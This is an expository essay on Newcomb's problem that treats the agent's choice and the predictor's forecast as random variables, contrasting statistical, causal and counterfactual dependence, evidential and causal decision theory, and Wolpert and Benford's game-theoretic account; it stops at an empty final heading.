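# Newcomb's problem with the predictor and the agent as random variables: statistical and causal dependence

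## What is Newcomb's problem, and what kinds of dependence does it involve?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. A reliable predictor forecasts whether an agent will take one box or two and fills the boxes accordingly. The agent then chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In Nozick's experience, almost everyone found the answer obvious, but people split about evenly over which answer was right. Philosophers were still divided in a 2020 survey, in which 39% favored taking both boxes and 31% favored taking one.

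Newcomb's problem is hard because the agent's choice is strong evidence about what a box contains but is made too late to affect the contents. To decide whether the agent should act on that evidence, we have to say what it means for one thing to "depend" on another.

### The story and the two arguments

An agent faces two boxes: a transparent one that always holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice, then put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left it empty if the forecast was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this and knows that the predictor's forecasts have almost always been right, but does not know the forecast.

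Tellings differ in detail. Nozick's predictor is a friendly being from another planet, Yudkowsky has a superintelligence from another galaxy, and in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* a demon scanned the agent's brain the night before. Both boxes are opaque in Nozick's article. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make one of them transparent because the exposition is easier and the structure stays the same. Nozick also discouraged coin-flipping: a predictor who foresees that the agent will randomise leaves the opaque box empty. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds that restriction unmotivated, though agents in the standard problem seldom have a reason to randomise anyway. Every version keeps the order of events and the pattern of payoffs:

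| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: both boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing uses expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the forecast is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. A one-boxer has a 90% chance of $1,000,000, worth $900,000 on average. A two-boxer has a 10% chance of $1,001,000 and a 90% chance of $1,000, worth $101,000 on average. One-boxing has the higher expected utility for any accuracy above 50.05%.

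The argument for two-boxing requires no probabilities. The money is already in the opaque box or already absent, and in either case two-boxing leaves the agent $1,000 better off, which is the difference between the lower and upper figures in each column of the table. An act dominates its rival if it does better in every possible state of the world, and according to the dominance principle, the agent should take the dominant act. Nozick strengthened the argument by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box. The friend would want the agent to take both boxes whether the opaque box was full or empty, so the agent knows the friend's advice without hearing it.

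Each of these principles fails in some cases. Dominance fails when the act influences the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail, and concludes that it is better not to study. The student overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed weighting each state by its probability given the act. This corrects the student's reasoning, and it also gives the expected values of $900,000 and $101,000 in Newcomb's problem.

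Schmidtz and Wright read Nozick's 1969 article as showing that Jeffrey's remedy can mislead too. In Nozick's example, Joe's father is either Stu, who died of a heritable disease, or Tom, who did not. The genes behind Stu's disease also incline people to academic life. Joe would rather be an academic than an athlete, but notices that athletes are less likely to be Stu's children. Nozick held that choosing athletics for that reason would be wild, since no career can change who Joe's father was. He conceded in a note that the example is not fully satisfactory, because Joe's preference for academic life ought to be as good a sign of the genes as the choice itself. The example still isolates the important feature, which is that the act is statistically linked to the state but does not influence it.

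Schmidtz and Wright redraw the table with columns for "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", so that neither act dominates. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000. One-boxing looks better if the first column is given a probability of 90%, but, as with the student's columns, the act influences which column obtains. If the predictor has already forecast one-boxing, the agent makes the forecast right by taking one box and wrong by taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a causal calculation that allows for this influence, and the result still favors two-boxing.

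### Choice and forecast as random variables

Probability theory makes the contrast exact. A random variable is a quantity that takes one of several values, each with a certain probability. Let A stand for the choice and F for the forecast, each with value 1 for one box and 2 for both boxes, so that the opaque box is full exactly when F = 1. The joint distribution of A and F lists the probability of every combination of their values. If half of all agents one-box, and the forecast is right 90% of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, the joint distribution is this:

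| | F = 1 | F = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| A = 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The even split between one-boxers and two-boxers is there for illustration; nothing in the story fixes it.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. P(F = 1 | A = 1), the probability that the box is full given that the agent one-boxes, is the share of the A = 1 cases in which F = 1 as well: 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The general rule is

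P(F = f | A = a) = P(A = a, F = f) / P(A = a),

provided that P(A = a) is above zero. For two-boxers the rule gives P(F = 1 | A = 2) = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1. The predictor's accuracy, q, is the probability that the forecast matches the choice, given the choice. Here q = 0.9.

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. For A and F, that would require P(F = 1 | A = 1) and P(F = 1 | A = 2) both to equal P(F = 1). Equivalently, each cell in the table would have to equal its row total times its column total. The top left cell is 0.45, but the product of its totals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so A and F are dependent. The test treats the two variables alike, so dependence in this sense has no direction. The choice and the forecast are each informative about the other, and the table does not show which came first.

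The numbers can stand for frequencies among many agents or for one agent's degrees of belief. Neal uses separate symbols for the two and requires, as a condition of the problem, that they agree, so nothing the agent privately knows should change the accuracy that an outside observer would assign to the forecast, given the choice. Isaac Levi objected to any probabilities for A in the agent's own reasoning, arguing that people who are still deliberating have no degrees of belief about what they will do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may sensibly have such beliefs. The dispute matters more for calculations that use P(F | A), which by the rule above has P(A) in its denominator, than for causal calculations, which can do without P(A).

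### Three kinds of dependence

Two variables are statistically dependent, as in the table, when learning the value of one changes the probability of the other. This can happen even when neither affects the other. For example, a barometer's needle and storms are statistically dependent because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings storms. Suppose the pressure is low on 20 of 100 days, and the needle points to "low" on exactly those 20. Storms follow on 15 of those days and on 4 of the other 80, so the probability of a storm is 0.75 when the needle points to "low" and 0.05 otherwise. If someone held the needle at "low" by hand on all 100 days, there would still be 19 storms, a probability of 0.19, and the same would be true if they held it at "high".

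The barometer case involves no causal dependence. One variable depends causally on another if setting the other from outside changes its probability. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow reports a closely related definition that the philosopher David Lewis gave for single events, on which one event depends causally on a separate event if its chance would be higher if that event occurred than if it didn't. This relation differs from causing in the everyday sense. Gallow discusses a case from Brian Hedden in which one person's rock is already flying towards a window, and a second person can throw a rock that will knock the first one aside and break the window instead. If the second person throws, the throw will cause the breakage, but the window will break either way, so its breaking does not depend on the throw. Gallow argues that causal dependence is what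 matters for decisions, because agents control only what their choices affect.

One variable counterfactually depends on another if it would have been different had the other been different. Lewis, in *Causation*, quotes David Hume's remark that with a cause and its effect, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". On one reading of such sentences, counterfactual and causal dependence very nearly coincide, but the sentences have more than one reading. Suppose that Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and that Jim is too proud to ask Jack for help today. On the standard reading, which Lewis (1979) describes, the past stays as it was, so if Jim did ask, the quarrel would still have taken place and Jim would somehow have overcome his pride. On a "back-tracking" reading, one reasons from the request to its likely causes and concludes that there was no quarrel. Lewis thought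 that some special contexts favour the back-tracking reading, and that the standard one returns when they end.

The question of whether there would have been a storm if the barometer's needle had pointed to "low" this morning is ambiguous in the same way. The answer is no if we imagine someone pushing the needle, but probably yes if we infer that the pressure would have been low.

### Causal graphs and interventions

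In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. For the barometer, arrows run from air pressure to the needle and to the storm, but there is no arrow between the needle and the storm. The usual graph for Newcomb's problem has the same shape. Arrows run from an earlier state of the agent, which the predictor examined, to the choice A and the forecast F, and from A and F to the payoff. The shared cause explains why A and F are statistically dependent. There is no arrow from A to F because the problem stipulates that the choice does not influence the forecast.

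An intervention, written do(A = a), sets a variable from outside and cuts the arrows that lead into it. This makes the variable independent of its parents, the variables with arrows into it, so it gives no information about them. Schwarz illustrates this with an experiment in which people in the treatment group take a treatment because the experimenter pays them to, so their taking it no longer indicates how much they care about their health. Moving the needle by hand is also an intervention. P(storm | needle low) is 0.75, but P(storm | do(needle low)) is 0.19. Schwarz reports a suggestion by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour that the two camps in decision theory really disagree about whether an agent's own deliberate choice counts as an intervention on A.

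### The two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that grew out of Jeffrey's remedy. An agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the act:

EU(a) = Σ P(F = f | A = a) × U(a, f), summed over both values of f.

U(a, f) is the value of the payoff when the choice is a and the forecast is f. At q = 0.9 the formula gives the same figures as before, $900,000 and $101,000. The formula needs only probabilities and utilities, which *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* counts as an advantage because probabilistic independence has a precise definition, while causal influence is a contested notion that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from the vocabulary of philosophy altogether.

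Causal decision theory (CDT) directs the agent to the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem the forecast lies beyond the reach of the choice, so the weights are the plain probabilities of the forecast:

EU(a) = Σ P(F = f) × U(a, f).

If p is P(F = 1), the expected payoff is $1,000,000 × p for one-boxing and $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p) for two-boxing, which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any p, so the agent does not need to know p.

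To cover cases in which acts do influence states, CDT needs a more general formula. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published one in 1978, developing an idea that Robert Stalnaker had put to Lewis in a letter of 1972. The agent asks how probable it is that the sentence "if I were to do a, then F would be f" is true. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, gives the rule, which in the present notation reads

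EU(a) = Σ P(A = a □→ F = f) × U(a, f).

The symbol □→ stands for "if it were the case that …, it would be the case that …". Suppose the opaque box is full. With the past held fixed, it is true that the box would be full if the agent took one box, and also true that it would be full if the agent took both. If the box is empty, both statements are false. Each statement therefore has probability p, and the formula reduces to the simple one. Gibbard and Harper also kept the evidential quantity, which they called "value", as a measure of how welcome the news of an act would be. They used "utility" for the measure of what an act achieves.

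Lewis's version dates from 1981. It puts the causal assumptions into the states themselves. A dependency hypothesis, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on the agent's present acts, and the expected utility of an act is

EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a, K), summed over the hypotheses.

There are four hypotheses about how the opaque box's contents depend on the agent's choice: the box is full whatever the agent does, empty whatever the agent does, full only if the agent one-boxes, or full only if the agent two-boxes. In the story, the last two have probability zero, and two-boxing yields $1,000 more under each of the first two. But an agent who gave probability r to "full only if I one-box", and none to its opposite, would gain $1,000,000 × r by one-boxing and forgo $1,000, so CDT would favour one-boxing as soon as r passed 0.001. Schmidtz and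 Wright reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no effect on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out an effect.

Lewis insisted that the weights be P(K), not P(K | A), because conditioning on the act would bring the evidence back in. He calls the evidential approach "an irrational policy of managing the news" in *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, a reprint of the 1981 paper). The two causal formulas agree whenever there is a definite fact about what each act would lead to. Gallow shows what can go wrong when there is no such fact. Someone offers a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, so each gets probability zero and the bet is assigned a value of zero, the same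 as refusing it. Lewis's hypotheses avoid this because they can specify chances instead of outcomes. The difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem, because the contents of the boxes are settled.

The remaining dispute is about how the agent should suppose an act in order to evaluate it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes two ways of supposing that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we suppose it as a discovery about the past, we infer that something prevented their use, because we know that Hitler did not use them. If we suppose it as a departure from what happened, we expect that he would have used them. Conditional probability involves the first kind of supposing, and CDT requires the second.

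The same distinction between statistical and causal dependence arises after the boxes are open. Suppose an agent two-boxed against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. Gallow observes that many people can hear two claims about this agent as both true. The first is that if the agent had one-boxed, the predictor would have forecast it and the agent would have had a million dollars. The second is that if the agent had one-boxed, the forecast would still have been two-boxing and the agent would have had nothing. The first claim backtracks from the choice to its causes and agrees with P(F | A), while the second holds the forecast fixed. This raises the question of whether the statistical dependence of F on A can stand in for counterfactual dependence when an agent asks what the forecast would be if the choice were different.

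## Which joint distribution does a reliable predictor imply?

Newcomb's problem describes the predictor only as reliable, and many joint distributions of choice and forecast fit that description. EDT favours one-boxing under some of them and two-boxing under others, including some in which the predictor is right 99% of the time.

### A table from two numbers

If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, two numbers fix the whole joint distribution. One is the accuracy q. The other is p, which from here on stands for the share of agents who one-box, P(A = 1), and no longer for the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxers make up a share p of all agents and the predictor is right about a share q of them, so the cell for A = 1 and F = 1 is p × q. The same reasoning fills the other cells:

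| | F = 1 | F = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | pq | p(1 − q) | p |
| A = 2 | (1 − p)(1 − q) | (1 − p)q | 1 − p |

With q = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the cells are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, as before. Wolpert and Benford use the general table in an appendix to *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), but apply the accuracy only to choices with nonzero probability. Each cell is P(A) times P(F | A), though one could also start from the forecast and multiply P(F) by P(A | F).

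Changing p leaves q the same but changes much of the rest of the joint distribution. If q is 0.9 and only 10 of 1,000 agents one-box, then 9 of the 10 one-boxers and 99 of the 990 two-boxers find the opaque box full. Two-boxers therefore get 99 of the 108 full boxes. The predictor still predicts 90% of each group correctly, but there are so many two-boxers that its errors about them outnumber its successes with one-boxers.

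### Three meanings of "90% accurate"

A claim that the predictor is 90% accurate could be about any of these:

- overall accuracy, P(F = A), the share of all forecasts that come true;
- accuracy given the choice, P(F = a | A = a), the share of one-boxers, or of two-boxers, whom the predictor gets right (this is q);
- accuracy given the forecast, P(A = f | F = f), the share of one-box forecasts, or of two-box forecasts, that come true.

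In the running example they all equal 0.9, which makes them easy to confuse. They come apart for other predictors:

| | Overall | About one-boxers | About two-boxers | When forecasting one box | When forecasting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| q = 0.9, but only 1% one-box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.999 |
| 10% of forecasts are "one box"; 90% of each kind come true | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
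| Always forecasts two-boxing; 1% one-box | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0.99 |

Both kinds of forecast made by the predictor in the third row usually come true, yet half of all one-boxers find the box empty. The last predictor forecasts two-boxing for everyone because 99% of people two-box. Its forecasts are right 99% of the time but always wrong about one-boxers. Since the box is always empty, an agent's choice tells them nothing about its contents.

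The original wording does not distinguish these cases. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) opens with a description in which the agent believes that the forecast of their choice will "almost certainly" be correct. Taken literally, this is a statement about P(F = A).

### When does EDT favour one-boxing?

EDT uses only the accuracy given the choice. Write M for the $1,000,000 and K for the $1,000 (a sum of money here, not one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses). A one-boxer expects M × P(F = 1 | A = 1). A two-boxer expects M × P(F = 1 | A = 2) plus K. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of one-boxing:

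EU(1) − EU(2) = M × [P(F = 1 | A = 1) − P(F = 1 | A = 2)] − K.

The quantity in square brackets, the gap, is the fraction of one-boxers who find the opaque box full minus the fraction of two-boxers who do. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing exactly when the gap exceeds K/M, which is 0.001, regardless of the share of one-boxers, p.

In the running example the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so one-boxing is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $799,000 more, the difference between the earlier figures of $900,000 and $101,000. With equal accuracies the gap is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which exceeds 0.001 exactly when q is above 0.5005.

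In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) states the rule for unequal accuracies as a condition on their average. EDT favours one-boxing when the average of the two accuracies given the choice exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. This is equivalent to the gap rule because the average equals (1 + gap)/2. Lewis remarks that 0.5005, the threshold when r is 0.001, is not a high standard, and that a very imperfect replica of the agent could meet it. He allows that r may be somewhat higher for an agent to whom each further dollar matters less. Reducing the larger prize raises the threshold more, but Neal points out that an accuracy above 0.55 would still be enough if the larger prize were only ten times the smaller.

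Nozick thought people would disagree only about a predictor who was almost certain to be right. He presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 each of us would take both boxes. EDT does not support that presumption, since at that accuracy the expected value under EDT is $600,000 for one-boxing and $401,000 for two-boxing. Neal expects many people would one-box at 0.6.

Assuming equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers is convenient, but a predictor may have to randomise to achieve it. Neal imagines a predictor who sorts people into two categories. The larger holds 80% of the population, of whom 5% one-box; the smaller holds 20%, of whom 55% one-box. Forecasting the majority choice in each category gives an accuracy of 0.733 for one-boxers and 0.894 for two-boxers. The highest equal accuracy these categories allow is 0.77, which the predictor reaches by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the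 smaller category and for a randomly chosen share of about 14% of the larger. This lowers overall accuracy from 0.87 to 0.77 and the gap from 0.63 to 0.54, which is still hundreds of times the minimum at which EDT recommends one-boxing.

Neal also recounts a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky offered 40 people a choice of this kind, with 20 points in one box and possibly 250 in the other. They told participants that a computer program had analysed their earlier answers, and that 92% of one-boxers but only 17% of two-boxers had found the 250 points. The gap between those figures is 0.75, against a threshold of 20/250 = 0.08. Sixty-five percent of the participants one-boxed. The program did not exist, but when the experimenters looked back over the answers, they found a simple rule that would have been right about 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers, a gap of 0.41. Neal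 warns that this probably overstates the rule's accuracy, since they chose and tested it on the same 40 people.

### The gap as a regression slope

A statistician with records of many past games might fit a straight line that predicts whether the box was full from whether the agent took one box. Let X be 1 for one-boxers and 0 for two-boxers, and let Y be 1 when the opaque box is full and 0 when it is empty. The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. The covariance is

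P(A = 1, F = 1) − P(A = 1)P(F = 1) = p(1 − p) × gap,

and the variance of X is p(1 − p), so the slope is the gap. In the running example the covariance is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20, the variance is 0.25, and the slope is 0.8. The line starts at 0.1, the rate of full boxes among two-boxers, and climbs to 0.9.

The correlation coefficient is a poorer guide because it varies with p. When 1% of agents one-box and q is still 0.9, the correlation falls from 0.8 to about 0.26, but the slope stays at 0.8 and EDT's advice doesn't change. The slope describes an association, whatever its cause, and for the barometer and the storm it is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70.

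### Is the problem underspecified?

In *Newcomb's many problems* (1975, reprinted in 1978), Isaac Levi criticizes the problem itself because "reliable" is imprecise. According to Neal, Levi takes it to mean that P(F = A) is close to 1. The predictor can then still have low accuracy for whichever choice is rare. EDT needs the accuracy given each choice, which is not specified in the story, so the problem has no determinate solution.

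Neal replies that requiring high accuracy conditional on the agent's choice is natural, because it measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. This seems right, since someone who forecasts two-boxing for everybody has not predicted anything about the agent in particular.

Levi's point is also limited, because with a reliable predictor it leaves EDT's advice open only when almost everyone makes the same choice. The gap equals 1 minus the error rate among one-boxers minus the error rate among two-boxers. For a given number of wrong forecasts, it is smallest when they all fall on the smaller group. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time overall and 10% of agents one-box. Even if every wrong forecast concerns a one-boxer, the predictor is wrong about only a tenth of them, and the gap is 0.9. At that accuracy, the gap can fall to zero only if the smaller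 group makes up no more than 1% of agents. With a split like the one among philosophers in 2020, 39% to 31%, the gap would be above 0.97 however the errors were distributed.

That possibility still affects what evidence an agent would need. Nozick's agent knows that the predictor has often been right about other people, many of them similar to the agent. But if nearly all of those people two-boxed, even a long run of successes would provide very little evidence about what one-boxers find in the opaque box.

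### What if the agent is certain of the choice?

Now let p be the agent's own degree of belief that they will one-box, and suppose they are certain they will two-box. Then p = 0, and both cells in the top row of the table are zero whatever q is. By the ratio rule, P(F = 1 | A = 1) is 0/0, which is undefined. EDT still values two-boxing at $101,000 but has no value for one-boxing to compare it with. CDT does not need P(A) here, so it still gives a value for both options. With P(F = 1) = 0.1, one-boxing is worth $100,000 and two-boxing $101,000.

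An agent that is sure it will not perform an act may still need to evaluate that act, because it may be the better choice. Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), discuss an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and can work out its own behaviour. If it knows that it will take the $5, conditioning on taking the $10 means dividing by zero, and further learning or thought does not remove the error. Soares and Fallenstein make the general point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that a sufficiently accurate description of the agent and its surroundings assigns probability zero to every act the agent will not take. The problem can also arise when the agent's description of itself is wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a learning agent may have a positive chance of taking an action to which its own model gives probability zero,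 and the model then gives no prediction of what follows.

One repair is to give every act a tiny positive probability. The conditional probability then exists, but it may describe the wrong cases. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take an inferior act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. Conditioning on the best act then means assuming that cosmic rays have hit the agent, so any harm they do counts against the act. A similar problem could arise in Newcomb's problem. If an agent is sure that they would one-box only through a twitch of the hand that no predictor could foresee, then one-boxing gives them no evidence about the forecast. For this agent, the forecast and the act are statistically independent, even if the predictor is right about 90% of people who one-box on purpose.

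The philosopher Alan Hájek proposes changing the mathematics instead, by taking conditional probability as the basic notion and deriving ordinary probabilities from it. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) argues that the ratio rule constrains conditional probabilities where both of its terms are defined and the denominator is above zero, but does not define them. For example, the probability of X given X should be 1 even if X has no probability. This approach suits Newcomb's problem well, since the natural reading of the story gives q directly. An agent certain of two-boxing can still hold that one-boxers find the box full 90% of the time. The proposal helps less with the $5 and $10 bills unless the agent has some independent source for the missing number.

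In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) defends his objection to assigning probabilities to A with an argument about bets. He considers an agent who prefers option a to option b and can bet on choosing a. The agent controls the outcome, so they should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize for the bet. If fair betting prices measure degrees of belief, the agent is already certain of choosing a. Option b is then no longer a serious possibility, so a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out.

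In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the link between bets and beliefs because a bet can change the outcome it is about. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. He also argues that someone certain of choosing the red wine can still choose the white. For Jeffrey's EDT, which relies on the ratio rule, Hájek would again prefer to take the conditional probabilities as basic. The gap rule would then work even for an agent who followed Levi and assigned no value to p, as long as the agent had another basis for the two conditional probabilities, such as the predictor's record with each kind of chooser.

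## Does the way the joint distribution is factorised decide the answer?

The joint distribution of the choice A and the forecast F can be factorised as P(A)P(F | A), which starts with the choice, or as P(F)P(A | F), which starts with the forecast. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, David Wolpert and Gregory Benford argue that one-boxers use the first factorisation and two-boxers use the second, and that this difference resolves the paradox. On their account, the two camps are playing different games, each with a clear best choice, and Newcomb's story does not specify which game it describes.

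Benford, a physicist, had published papers with William Newcomb. Benford recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no reason to fight a "God-like being". Wolpert had earlier proved that every prediction algorithm fails on at least one prediction task, and he and Benford adapted the mathematics from that proof. They released their argument in February 2010, revised it that September and published a version in the journal *Synthese* in 2013.

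### Fearful's game and Realist's game

Wolpert and Benford represent the two camps with characters called Fearful and Realist. Fearful one-boxes because the forecast will match whatever he does. Realist two-boxes because the predictor has already made the forecast, so Realist can choose independently of it. They disagree about which probabilities the agent controls and which the predictor controls.

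In Fearful's game, the agent sets P(A) and the predictor sets P(F | A). The agent's strategy is a single number, p, the probability of one-boxing. The predictor's strategy is a pair of accuracies. If both equal q, the agent's expected payoff is

p × qM + (1 − p) × [(1 − q)M + K].

At q = 0.9 this comes to p × $900,000 + (1 − p) × $101,000, which is highest when p = 1, so Fearful should one-box for certain. Wolpert and Benford mostly assume a perfect predictor, in which case he receives $1,000,000.

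In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(F). The agent picks a probability for each choice, h(1) and h(2), and keeps to them whatever the forecast, so that P(A | F) = h(A) for both values of F. The joint distribution is then h(A)P(F), and the expected payoff simplifies to

M × P(F = 1) + K × h(2).

The agent has no control over the first term, and the second is highest when h(2) = 1. Realist should therefore two-box with probability 1, whatever P(F) is. If P(F = 1) is 0.5, he expects $501,000 from two-boxing and $500,000 from one-boxing.

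The two games give different tables even for agents who one-box half the time and find the opaque box full half the time:

| | Fearful's game: F = 1 | Fearful's game: F = 2 | Realist's game: F = 1 | Realist's game: F = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A = 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gap is 0.8 in Fearful's game and zero in Realist's, so EDT recommends one-boxing in Fearful's game and two-boxing in Realist's. Realist's predictor does no better than a coin toss, because its accuracy is P(F = 1) for one-boxers and P(F = 2) for two-boxers, and these always average one half.

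Wolpert and Benford point out that the predictor chooses two numbers in Fearful's game but only one in Realist's. The joint distribution is a table of four cells that add up to 1, so it has three free numbers. Fearful and his predictor choose three between them, so they can produce any joint distribution. Realist and his predictor choose two, and can produce only the distributions in which choice and forecast are independent. Realist's tables are therefore a special case of Fearful's, and the games differ in more than how the same table is written. This makes the difference more important than Wolpert and Benford suggest.

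### The proof that the games cannot be combined

Wolpert and Benford extend ordinary game theory to rule out a mixed reading of Newcomb's story, in which the agent has Realist's freedom and the predictor has the accuracy that Fearful expects. They treat a player's strategy as the set of all joint distributions that fit what the player has fixed. Many joint distributions remain possible if the agent fixes p at 0.5, and many remain possible if the predictor fixes both accuracies at 0.9. Only one distribution belongs to both sets, and it is the left half of the table above.

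*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* calls a game proper if every combination of strategies allows exactly one joint distribution. A game is under-played if some combination allows several, and over-played if some combination allows none. The players in an over-played game cannot all choose freely, because some of their combined choices would break the laws of probability.

One of the three mixtures in the revised version gives the agent Fearful's control over P(A) and the predictor Realist's control over P(F). Wolpert and Benford find that this is Realist's game again, but only because they build independence into the predictor's strategy. Without that assumption the game is under-played, since both halves of the table above have the same marginals, P(A = 1) = 0.5 and P(F = 1) = 0.5.

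Another mixture gives the agent Realist's control over P(A | F) and the predictor Fearful's control over P(F | A). It comes closest to Newcomb's story, and a proof in the appendix shows that it is over-played. Take the general table built from p and q. If the agent chooses independently of the forecast, the ratio of one-boxing to two-boxing must be the same under both forecasts:

pq / [(1 − p)(1 − q)] = p(1 − q) / [(1 − p)q].

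If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the factor p/(1 − p) cancels, leaving q² = (1 − q)², which is true only when q = 0.5. In the running example, the ratio is 9 to 1 under a one-box forecast and 1 to 9 under a two-box forecast. With a perfect predictor, each forecast goes with only one kind of choice, so the ratios cannot match either. Therefore, no accuracy above one half is compatible with complete freedom to choose h.

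The remaining mixture lets each player use both kinds of strategy. It includes the combination that the proof excludes, so it fails as well.

For example, if the agent decides by a coin toss that nobody can foresee, the predictor's two accuracies average one half, however skilled the predictor is. In Wolpert and Benford's own example, the agent two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast, so no predictor can be perfect. Realist's kind of freedom would thus allow the agent to lower the predictor's accuracy at will. Nozick's rule that randomisers find the opaque box empty excludes such agents from the problem.

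The proof has two exceptions, which Wolpert and Benford state. If p = 1, the agent is certain to one-box, so P(A = 1 | F) is 1 under either forecast and the choice is independent of the forecast at any accuracy. If p = 0, the agent is certain to two-box, and the choice is again independent of the forecast. These two acts are the ones that Fearful and Realist recommend, and the only options in Newcomb's story. A footnote adds that one-boxing is the better of the two, because it pays $1,000,000 against a perfect predictor.

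For these pure choices, the conflict is instead over P(F). At q = 0.9, P(F = 1) is 0.9 if the agent is certain to one-box and 0.1 if the agent is certain to two-box, but in Realist the predictor alone sets P(F). This is a contradiction if deciding to one-box means switching to a joint distribution with p = 1 and q still 0.9. A defender of two-boxing can reject that description of a decision. An undecided agent with p = 0.5 can believe that P(F = 1) is 0.5, that P(F = 1 | A = 1) is 0.9, and that neither act would alter the forecast. These beliefs are consistent with the laws of probability, and under Lewis's version of CDT the agent should use the 0.5.

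The February preprint also has a footnote about an agent who can first pick which game to play. Against a perfect predictor, Fearful's game is worth $1,000,000. Realist's is worth M × P(F = 1) + K, which is higher only if P(F = 1) exceeds 0.999. The footnote has the correct threshold, but its advice below that threshold is to choose Fearful's game and take both boxes. Since two-boxing in that game pays $1,000, "both boxes" must be a slip for "one box". The revised version omits the footnote.

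### The order of the factors and the control over them

Any joint distribution can be factorised either way, as the revised version notes. Suppose q is 0.9 and only 1% of agents one-box. If we start with the choice, the probability of one-boxing and finding the box full is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. If we start with the forecast, P(F = 1) is 0.108 and P(A = 1 | F = 1) is 9/108, and their product is again 0.009. EDT's figures of $900,000 and $101,000 follow from the joint probabilities, so they are the same either way. A one-boxer could use Realist's order, or a two-boxer Fearful's, without having a reason to change their mind.

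The games differ because of a further claim, that one factor stays the same when a player changes the other. In the barometer example, anyone who treated the 75% chance of a storm after a "low" reading as fixed while holding the needle at "low" would expect 75 storms in 100 days instead of 19. In records from a season with more low-pressure days, however, the needle would point to "low" more often, and storms would still follow about 75% of those readings.

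P(F | A) is similar. If the organisers recruited more people who were going to one-box, p would rise, and the predictor would still be right about 90% of each group. Fearful needs the stronger assumption that P(F | A) also stays fixed when the agent, standing in front of the boxes, decides what to do. This assumption is about what the decision can influence, and two-boxers reject it.

Wolpert and Benford say that their solution needs only probability theory and the axioms of expected utility, not controversial concepts such as causality. Their working paper for the Santa Fe Institute likewise attributes the paradox to two "probabilistic structures". Yet control over a distribution plays the same role in their games as causal influence does in CDT. In footnotes to the preprint, they themselves describe the games in terms of causal graphs, where the choice influences the forecast in Fearful's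 game and the two are causally independent in Realist's. They add that a conventional version of Fearful's game would have the agent move before the predictor, contrary to the order of events in Newcomb's story. Realist's game instead gives up the assumption that the predictor is reliable.

### Accuracy, payoffs and time

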